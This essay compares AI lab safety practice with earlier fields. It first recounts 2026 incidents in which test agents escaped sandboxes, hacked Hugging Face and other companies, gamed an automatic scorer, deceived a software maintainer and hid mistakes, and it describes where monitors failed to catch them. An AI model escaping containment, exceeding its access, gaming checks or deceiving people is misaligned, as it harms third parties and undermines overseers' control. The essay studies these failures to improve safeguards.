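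On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the route they knew about. They restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its test agents, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been looking at the same stolen passwords. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

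METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later examined the agents' records. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI initially said the agents attacked to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The version of the scorer that OpenAI used didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

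The three missed warnings call for different remedies. In May, the people who saw the behaviour needed a way to tell the people who could respond to it. In June, responders had the main facts but misjudged how serious they were. Nothing bad had yet happened outside OpenAI, so their decision fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people judge a near miss by its outcome. In July, responders repaired a broken service and a security flaw, but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for another way out.

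### Monitoring that existed but wasn't running

OpenAI already had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many of the most advanced training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says that if the current version of the software had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

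That claim is plausible, but it is about the monitoring OpenAI had in late August. By then, investigators had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, so the claim doesn't establish how the July version would have performed. A day's warning is also short compared with the 46 days between the first unauthorized internet access and the break-in. And an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when staff must pause a test.

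When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the records of its own break-ins, they missed the one the company considered most worrying. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors also treated the situation as simulated. A different set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

OpenAI had also left out a much simpler safeguard, the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In a later experiment, using them could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, but telling a model which computers are off limits doesn't obviously make a test of hacking skill less accurate.

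The choice of tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). Similarly, some of the simulated targets were unreachable in the hacking tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

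### One tester and four companies

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and found three break-ins the next day. That review covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic found in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious.

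Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had started a company-wide security push in early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By the company's own account, the push missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

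Even though it left that gap, the security push is one of the better examples of an AI lab preparing for a problem in advance. Anthropic strengthened its defences because it expected more capable models and attackers, months before it knew about the break-ins. This may not have been pure foresight, because Booth reported that Anthropic disclosed in April that an internal copy of a Mythos model had gained unauthorized access. A researcher, who was having lunch in a park, found out when the model sent an email.

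All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organizations during Irregular's tests. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said that no model had escaped from a sandbox and that the problems had been resolved.

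Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has collected these cases on a blog, quotes a report that Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it hadn't thought it needed to disclose them, because the model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real.

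Four developers that use the same tester are not four independent sources of warning. Once Anthropic found the problem, the companies warned each other quickly. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a related case on 29 July. But the earliest known break-in was in January. If Anthropic, Irregular or the victim had noticed it then, Irregular could have fixed the fault before Google's tests in May, assuming the same fault caused the later break-ins.

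On 30 July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then revised its explanation, concluding that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the break-ins, but it would have left the models prone to the same behaviour the next time containment failed.

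### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. Unlike the others, it had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the volunteer maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

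AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a total of 17, with 15 by Mythos 5. AISI's figure is better because AISI investigated the runs itself and OpenAI (2026) also gives 19.

Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the number of runs with at least one action is more informative than the total number of actions. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included an action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%), which contained both of Sol's actions. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places and later agents found and used them.

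AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It started the test four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. AISI may not have known about Anthropic's decision, which became public only on 30 July. But OpenAI's announcement alone was a good reason to ask what the agents might do with open internet access.

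### OpenAI's September disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which models had hidden mistakes, looked for passwords they weren't supposed to have and uploaded files to public websites (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). The earliest was in October 2025, when a model put a user's material on a public file-sharing service without asking. OpenAI also promised to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

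*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, Associated Press) lists more incidents that became public over the following days. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister announced an intrusion into a public Australian health statistics portal, which held no personal information. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed unexpected visits to US government websites. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the next day, and on 28 September it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

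This was OpenAI's second pause. It had suspended one kind of training on its newest planned products after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The September list provides little evidence about whether the safeguards OpenAI added after July work, because the Australian intrusion happened on 18 June and several of the other dated cases are from May or earlier. These cases are precursors that OpenAI found or disclosed late, and they add to the warnings it missed. A fairer test would count incidents that began after September, allowing for how much harder OpenAI is now looking for them.

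### What anyone had foreseen

After an event, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias makes it easy to write stories about ignored warnings. A simple protection is to decide beforehand to count something as foreseen only if a document dated before the event describes it, and to apply that rule to everyone.

The rule excludes a good deal, including the Institute for Security and Technology's August commentary. On 20 July, nine days after the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI published an account of another internal model that had got out of its sandbox. In a technical report from August, OpenAI says it designed its test environment to guard against unauthorized network activity and poor visibility into what models did. That may well be true, but because the report is from August, an outsider would need to see the original design documents to give OpenAI credit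 for it.

Several relevant documents came out before the Hugging Face break-in. In its 2025 framework update, OpenAI named models "undermining safeguards" as a possible source of severe harm. Anthropic published its disclosure about the Mythos model in April 2026, after its own first break-in in January. METR reported in May 2026 that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. In the tabletop exercises of 2025, officials had struggled to respond to a loss of control.

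The test itself may also have prompted a warning. Willison gives 11 May as the date of the paper that introduced it, and Forlini reports that the test's creators suspected some tasks were impossible. If they wrote that in May, they had identified one of the causes but had not predicted how the agents would respond to it.

These documents warned about containment failures in general, but none of them mentioned that developers ran their least restricted models in tests with little or no live monitoring. An engineer who had read all of them in June would still not have known which monitor to turn on.

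The rule favours vague documents, because "models may undermine safeguards" will fit almost any incident, and it leaves out warnings that never came true. It is also unfair to people who gave warnings in private. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", and some colleagues may have written memos that nobody outside the company has seen. A stricter version would also require the document to be specific enough for someone to act on.

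### How each method would have fared

By the same rule, the methods for anticipating failures get little credit for this case, because each could have exposed the monitoring gap only if somebody had asked a particular question.

| Method | On the public record before July 2026 | Question that would have exposed the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-mortem | No AI lab's own pre-mortem | Why did an outside company notice before we did? |
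| Threat model | Broad categories, such as models undermining safeguards | What can an agent reach from inside a test, and who would see it? |
| Hazard analysis | A proposal to try STPA at AI labs | Who can stop a test, and what will they know at the time? |
| Safety case | Arguments mostly about models in release or regular use | What evidence shows that we would notice an escape from a test? |
| Rehearsal | Crisis exercises, and an attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring | If we stage an alarm during a test, does anyone stop it? |

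All five questions look obvious now, which is a reason to distrust them. A more useful test is which methods would have led analysts to ask their questions before anyone knew the answers. STPA does well on this test because it requires analysts to ask what happens if someone fails to give a stop order, even if they can't imagine why that would happen. A safety case has a similar advantage because work has to wait until each claim has evidence. But both methods would have failed if the analysts had included released products and left out the tests.

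A pre-mortem depends on who takes part. In June, someone at OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet. If that person had joined a pre-mortem on the hacking tests, they would probably have named the right reason for failure within minutes, while the rest of the team would have had to guess.

Only a rehearsal could have shown how the on-call staff would respond to a real alarm. An analyst can write "the engineer lets the test continue" in a table without learning how likely that is, but a staged alarm in early June might have shown the likelihood.

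A simple checklist might have worked as well at OpenAI as any of these methods. A lab could list four places where its models run (training, its own tests, partners' tests and internal coding) and three safeguards (isolation, live monitoring and a person with authority to stop the run), then mark each of the 12 combinations "yes", "no" or "don't know". OpenAI would have had to write "no" for live monitoring of these tests. This takes no imagination, because the lab is only checking where it uses safeguards it already has.

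The list would not have caught Anthropic's problem so easily. Anthropic and its partner both believed the partner's test environments were closed, so Anthropic would have written "yes" for isolation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved.

### What the record leaves out

Because prevented failures leave nothing to report, the record makes anticipatory design look worse than it is, though nobody can say by how much.

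Anthropic partly got around this problem by training a model without one of its protections. Before the break-ins, it had already started removing training tasks that rewarded models for cheating. It flagged more than 10% of its training environments during a freeze that began in April, and reinstated them only after repairs. To see what this work might have prevented, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

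This is better evidence for a preventive measure than a clean record would be, because it includes a comparison. But the researchers gave the model a high concentration of the worst environments, while an ordinary training run without the checks would have mixed them with many sound ones, so the experiment probably makes the checks look more effective than they were. It was also entirely simulated, and Anthropic was assessing its own work.

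The failures that did become public are also a biased sample, because companies differed greatly in how long they took to notice failures and disclose them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organization knew | When the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three known break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
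| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Google's three break-ins | May | July | 18 September |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | 18 June | Not public | 24 September |

Google's cases became public because a newspaper asked. Meta confirmed its case after The Information reported it. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages and, in May, had attacked RubyGems, a public software library. Anthropic's seven bad runs are known only because it looked for them, and other developers may have had similar cases that they never looked for. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

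The companies also decided how much outsiders could examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the period from 7 to 13 July. They received records from about 1,300 agents, enough to correct the account of the agents' motives. But that period excluded the sighting in late May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the response on 5 July. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to explain what staff knew and why they didn't act, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing those decisions. Anthropic's later agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, is wider. It covers records from outside the period of the break-ins and lets employees share confidential information.

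## Safety design ahead of accidents in other fields

The public record of AI failures covers only a few years, and the companies involved control much of it. Nuclear power, genetics, spaceflight, submarines and offshore oil have longer records. In some of these fields people designed safeguards before any disaster, and in others only afterwards. These cases are a good place to look for evidence on the fourth level, whether designing ahead reduces harm, although they are a poor sample because people mostly write about famous precautions and famous disasters.

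### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission checked reactor designs against a list of "credible" accidents, the worst of which was a large pipe break that quickly drained the cooling water. Early attempts to estimate the likelihood of such accidents went badly. In 1953 General Electric, which ran plutonium reactors for the government, tried to combine the chances of all the small malfunctions that could lead to a disaster. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, recounts that the company's staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure. In 1965 a contractor's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe ran as low as 1 in 10 quadrillion a year, which would mean that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

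In 1972 the Commission began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 50 people spent three years building fault trees for two reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

The study found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and that large breaks mattered less. After a large break, the pressure drops and automatic pumps can flood the core. In a small leak, the pressure stays high, so operators have to use a different set of pumps to keep the core covered, and they can make mistakes.

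The study's numbers caused more trouble than its findings. Before publication, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the fault trees but found that the study had understated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disagreed about the direction of the error and concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. A senior official later recalled that the withdrawal had a chilling effect on the staff.

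Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should but then failed to close, creating a small leak. The President's Commission on the accident found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone to the valve. The operators, whose training had not prepared them for this, misread what was happening and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

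The study had identified the right kind of accident more than three years before Three Mile Island. It had not described operators turning off the pumps because of a misleading instrument, and neither of its two reactors had the same design as the one at Three Mile Island. But before the accident, the near miss at Davis-Besse had shown that a stuck valve could mislead operators. In 1976 the government's safety advisers had also recommended more analysis of unlikely accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation, but it got its licence two years later with the issue unresolved.

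Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that Three Mile Island "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Practice changed after the accident, and by 1982 risk assessment had become important in licensing and inspections. That year the NRC published a report on 52 significant events at American reactors between 1969 and 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The NRC was still slow to act on some of the study's warnings. The study had identified a total loss of mains and backup power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

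*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an essay on whether the reactor study has lessons for AI, finds little relevance, partly because the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few salient ones. That is a fair warning, but the study also ranked its accidents, and it moved small leaks up the ranking when most safety work was about large ones. The study deserves more credit for that change in ranking than for including small leaks.

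The study also had gaps. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged 628 cables important to safety. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, describe the study's treatment of that fire as cursory. Analysts built detailed fire models only as lessons from the fire became available. The study covered only reactors at full power, and in 1990 French analysts showed that the risk during low power and shutdown could be comparable.

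### Predicted and observed accident rates

Reactor makers went on using fault trees to produce very low estimates of accident risk. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 claim by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. The lab with three barriers around its hacking tests got its one-in-a-million figure in the same way. Both calculations multiply the three failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

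Raju compared reactor makers' accident predictions with the world's accident record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and eight had suffered core damage, about one for every 1,900 reactor-years. The makers of three newer designs predicted between one and seven accidents in 10 million reactor-years. Even at the highest predicted rate, the expected number of accidents over the whole record is 0.01.

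| Prediction | Reactors it is compared with | Accidents expected | Accidents observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year (makers' figures for newer designs) | All commercial reactors to 2012 | 0.01 | 8, or 6 if Fukushima counts once |
| 1 in 10,000 (a conservative figure for common designs) | All reactors, 10,000–15,000 reactor-years | 1 to 1.5 | 3, or 5 if Fukushima counts three times |
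| 1 in 20,000 (average of recent American estimates) | American reactors, 3,840 reactor-years | 0.2 | 1 |

Raju concludes that the industry's figures are wrong beyond any reasonable doubt, and argues that even large improvements in safety over time can't make them credible. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But those figures were for new designs, and the accidents happened at older reactors. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a figure of one in a million from anyone, though it doesn't show how safe the new designs are.

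The middle row of the table comes from *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). Its result depends on whether the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident or three, which makes the total three or five. If 1.5 accidents are expected, the chance of three or more is about 19%, and the chance of five or more is about 2%. Counting Fukushima once is the fairer test, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns and they were therefore not independent. By that count the predictions look optimistic, but the evidence is weak.

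Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC in answer to critics after Fukushima, object to any worldwide average because it treats Chernobyl and an American reactor as interchangeable and leaves out the changes plants have made since their accidents. American estimates for American plants average about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that had been the true rate all along, the chance of at least one accident in the American record would have been about 17%, so Three Mile Island doesn't contradict it. Most of these estimates date from after 2008, but the 1975 study's figure for a fleet of 100 reactors works out to about the same rate. If the true rate had been 12 times lower, as Science Applications' review might suggest, the chance would have been under 2%.

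The American record includes only one accident, which is too few to tell a good prediction from a mediocre one. Siu and colleagues estimate that the true accident rate could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. Predictions have been more accurate where there is more data. NRC studies found that the failure rates analysts had assumed for individual components generally agreed with experience, as did their figures for four of the five types of safety system examined.

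Risk assessment has changed what plants build, which is evidence on the third level. Between the mid-1990s and the recent estimates, the calculated chance of core damage somewhere in the United States fell from about 1% a year to 0.5%, partly because plants made improvements and partly because analysts changed their models. Both figures are predictions, and the accident record doesn't help to check them because ten years without an accident would be likely at either rate, with a probability of 90% at the old rate and 95% at the new one.

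### Asilomar and the danger that did not appear

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria, a laboratory strain of a species that lives in the human gut, might escape and spread cancer. Although nobody had fallen ill, Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked scientists worldwide to suspend the most worrying kinds of work.

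About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and "biological containment", meaning bacteria so weakened that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. No usable strain existed yet, and developing and certifying one took well over a year. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into detailed rules for the researchers it funded.

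The NIH began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA research in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special containment. It did so partly because scientists had tested the feared hazard. One NIH team put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Paul Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments without any reported harm to public health.

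That outcome is no evidence that the rules prevented anything. There was still no harm after the NIH relaxed them, so the danger was most likely much smaller than people had feared. Compliance was also imperfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California cloned a rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

Asilomar is better evidence that people can agree on safeguards before an accident, build them, and remove them once tests show they are unnecessary. It partly answers Wildavsky's objection to guarding against hypothetical dangers, because the precautions became much less burdensome as researchers learned more. But the scientists could study the hazard safely, on a small scale and within a few years. Precautions are much harder to remove when the only way to test whether they are needed is to risk the disaster.

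### The lunar quarantine

NASA also prepared for a danger that turned out not to exist, but it left a detailed record of how well the preparations worked. In July 1964, scientists and officials at a conference concluded that they couldn't rule out life on the Moon. They recommended isolating returning astronauts for at least three weeks and examining lunar samples behind "absolute biological barriers". NASA built a laboratory for this in Houston, and it opened in June 1967 with a 547-page protocol.

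The barriers had a gap before anyone reached the laboratory. NASA originally planned to lift the capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts still inside. In October 1966, it found that no carrier had a crane rated to do that in high seas, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*. The astronauts would have to open the hatch in the ocean. The committee responsible for preventing contamination accepted this, reasoning that filters would clean the cabin air and the astronauts would wear isolation suits. It gave little weight to the dust they would bring in from the Moon.

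The committee raised the problem of dust again in April 1968. It also pointed out that the capsule would vent its air into the atmosphere on the way down. By then NASA was committed to its mission plan. It found that a suitable filter would weigh 30 pounds, decided that this was too heavy and went ahead without one.

Under the protocol, saving a life took priority over quarantine. This was humane, but it meant NASA would have taken an astronaut out of quarantine for any medical emergency the laboratory couldn't treat, which could have included a serious infection from the Moon.

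Rehearsals exposed many of the laboratory's faults. In February 1969 outside experts found equipment problems, too few technicians and incomplete training. During a month-long simulation in March, the vacuum chamber for opening samples broke down repeatedly. For the June rehearsal, the month before Apollo 11 returned, a senior manager temporarily replaced the laboratory's director. Technical staff thought the rehearsal went as badly as the March simulation, but the temporary director declared it a success and certified the laboratory.

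The equipment then leaked, as the rehearsals had suggested it would. The Deccan Herald reports that 24 workers went into quarantine in the weeks after Apollo 11 because they were exposed to lunar material. After Apollo 12, a cut glove sent another 11 people into quarantine, and some others who were exposed fled before the guards arrived. NASA dropped the quarantine from Apollo 15 onwards because the samples appeared lifeless, according to Scientific American.

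*The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* quotes the historian Dagomar Degroot, who studied the episode: "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." The sequence of leaks supports that judgment. NASA thought lunar life very unlikely, so it could reasonably have decided that drowning was a greater danger to its astronauts than microbes were to the Earth. But it publicly described the laboratory's capabilities as unprecedented and did not explain its compromise.

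### SUBSAFE after the loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, that the water shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

The Navy had some warning about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the shipyard had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the work did not delay the vessel (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). About 14% of those were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

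The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, less than two months after the sinking. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out or help a submarine recover if water gets in. For each of these parts, the Navy must have records showing that the design, material, construction and testing met the requirements. Without the records, it can't certify the submarine, even if the work was good. Within the organization, one group sets the technical rules, another manages the submarines and a third audits compliance.

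Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE certified. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) confirms that no fully certified submarine had been lost by 2018. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 18 submarines between 1963 and 2018.

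Chance can't explain that difference, but SUBSAFE may not explain most of it. Many of the early losses Cox lists involved collisions or running aground, often in primitive submarines. Only three submarines in service sank between the end of the Second World War and SUBSAFE, or about one every six years. One of those had a battery explosion and another collided with a ship, leaving Thresher as the only loss of the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If SUBSAFE had no effect and such losses continued at one every 18 years, there was about a 5% chance of none between 1963 and 2018.

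Fires and collisions have not sunk an American submarine since 1963 either, although SUBSAFE doesn't cover them. Something else must also have helped, perhaps better training or the change from diesel to nuclear power. And because the Navy began the programme in response to an accident, that accident automatically falls in the "before" period, which makes the before-and-after comparison too favourable to SUBSAFE.

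Sullivan told Congress that the evidence on Scorpion's loss pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have addressed, but NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, says the submarine sank for unknown reasons. The cause of Thresher's loss is also disputed, because acoustic experts argue that recordings would have picked up a leak at that depth.

SUBSAFE very probably reduces harm, because faulty joints can sink a submarine and the programme finds them. It may also have helped that the Navy didn't know exactly what had gone wrong. It couldn't just replace one type of joint, so it looked at everything that might have contributed.

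The programme still deteriorated. After incidents and poor audit results in the mid-1980s, a review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy now requires annual training in which staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

### Piper Alpha and offshore safety cases

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and 167 people died. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through the connecting pipelines after the fire began.

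Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the company had received warnings of both problems. A worker's death on the platform in September 1987 had exposed weaknesses in the permits and handovers meant to keep each shift informed of the previous shift's work. Consultants had warned that a long fire fed by the gas pipelines could destroy the structure, but managers thought such a fire was too unlikely to justify more protection against it.

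The inquiry's 1990 report recommended that every operator write a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Regulations followed in 1992, and from late 1995 no installation could operate in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its case.

Britain had produced offshore gas for about 21 years when Piper Alpha exploded, and had no comparable disaster in the 30 years after the regulations. At an average rate of one such disaster every 21 years, the chance of 30 years without one would be about 24%, even with no improvement in safety. As with Thresher, that rate is based on the accident that prompted the new rules.

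Other changes came at the same time. In 1989, before the inquiry had reported, the government required emergency valves on pipelines to stop fuel from other platforms feeding a fire on one. These valves alone might have saved many of the people who died on Piper Alpha. A new regulator also took over responsibility for offshore safety. Later, the fields aged and production declined.

Oil and gas leaks are a better measure than disasters because they happen more often. Companies have reported them to a central database since October 1992, as the inquiry recommended, and the number of major leaks fell over the following two decades. But no comparable count exists from before the regulations. The fall could be partly due to safety cases, but it could also be due to the valves, the inspectors or fear of another Piper Alpha.

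### Foreseen, ignored and badly guarded against

People had foreseen the dangers behind most of these failures. Before Three Mile Island, Thresher and Piper Alpha, someone had documented or measured the relevant weakness. The Apollo planners knew about most of the gaps in their quarantine and left them open. The Browns Ferry fire is closer to an unforeseen failure, since analysts modelled fires in detail only afterwards.

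Accident histories probably exaggerate how often people ignore good warnings, because investigators search for warnings after a disaster and will usually find some in a large organization. Nobody has counted the submarines that sailed with bad joints and returned safely, or the consultants who warned of fires that never started. Warnings can also miss important details. Analysts had foreseen small leaks at reactors, but not that operators would shut off the pumps because of a misleading light.

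Still, the warnings about Thresher's joints and the capsule's air vent were specific enough to act on, but other concerns took priority. The shipyard could test joints only if this didn't delay the submarine, and NASA thought a filter for the vent would be too heavy. Because people had died in accidents, the Navy's auditors and engineers gained the power to withhold a submarine's certification after 1963, and Britain's offshore regulator gained the power to refuse a safety case after 1992.

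Asilomar is the exception. The scientists who warned of the risks were the ones doing the experiments, so they could stop on their own. The NIH could also withhold money from a university that broke the rules. It could not do this to private companies, which followed the rules voluntarily.

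## From a foreseen failure to a working safeguard

The Navy had some warning about Thresher's joints and still lost the submarine. An AI lab with a long and accurate list of risks can end up in the same position. Before a listed failure becomes one that the lab is protected against, somebody has to do six things:

1. Give the failure an owner.
2. Set a trigger, meaning a measurable event that obliges the lab to act.
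3. Check that the safeguard covers every stage of development.
4. Test the safeguard itself.
5. Give someone the authority to stop work.
6. Decide what has to be true before work restarts.

A lab that does each of these properly nine times out of ten, independently, completes all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

### One failure through all six steps

Suppose that in January a lab lists the failure "an agent leaves its sandbox and nobody notices". It already has a monitor, a program that reads agents' reasoning and actions and pages a duty engineer, but the monitor covers only employees' coding agents.

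The lab makes the head of monitoring the owner and gives that person a budget and a deputy. The head of evaluations would be a worse choice, because stopping a test delays their own results.

Monitoring every test takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The lab therefore has to decide at what score monitoring becomes compulsory. It believes that a model able to solve 60% of its practice hacking tasks could escape, and the best score rises by 5 percentage points a month. The lab measures scores every two months, so its latest figure may be two months old, and extending the monitor takes another two months. The trigger should therefore be no higher than 60 − 5 × (2 + 2), or 40%. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the trigger has to fall to 20%.

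By this arithmetic, a lab that tests less often needs an earlier trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The same revision dropped a fixed safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective computing power, because Anthropic could not yet confidently predict how large a margin it needed. Both reasons are sensible, but together the changes left more to judgment.

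In May a model scores 43%, which sets off the trigger. The owner checks everywhere the lab runs agents and finds that the monitor doesn't cover tests at an outside partner, because the records stay on the partner's computers. The lab runs no model above the trigger at the partner until it receives those records live.

Next, the owner stages 40 harmless escapes without warning the duty engineers. The monitor flags 36, and the engineers stop 30 of the runs within half an hour. The safeguard therefore works 75% of the time, although a test of the software alone would have given 90%. In some of the six flagged runs that they didn't stop in time, the page went to someone on holiday.

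The duty engineer may stop any run without asking permission, and no manager may hold a mistaken stop against them. Before the run restarts, someone has to show how the agent got out, why it tried, whether other environments have the same fault, and that the monitor catches a staged repeat. A person who isn't waiting for the results then decides whether to restart. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, responders had closed the route they knew about but hadn't dealt with why the agents were looking for a way out.

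### Capability thresholds

Frontier safety frameworks apply the idea of a trigger to a whole company. The versions below are the newest published ones with details available, although Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

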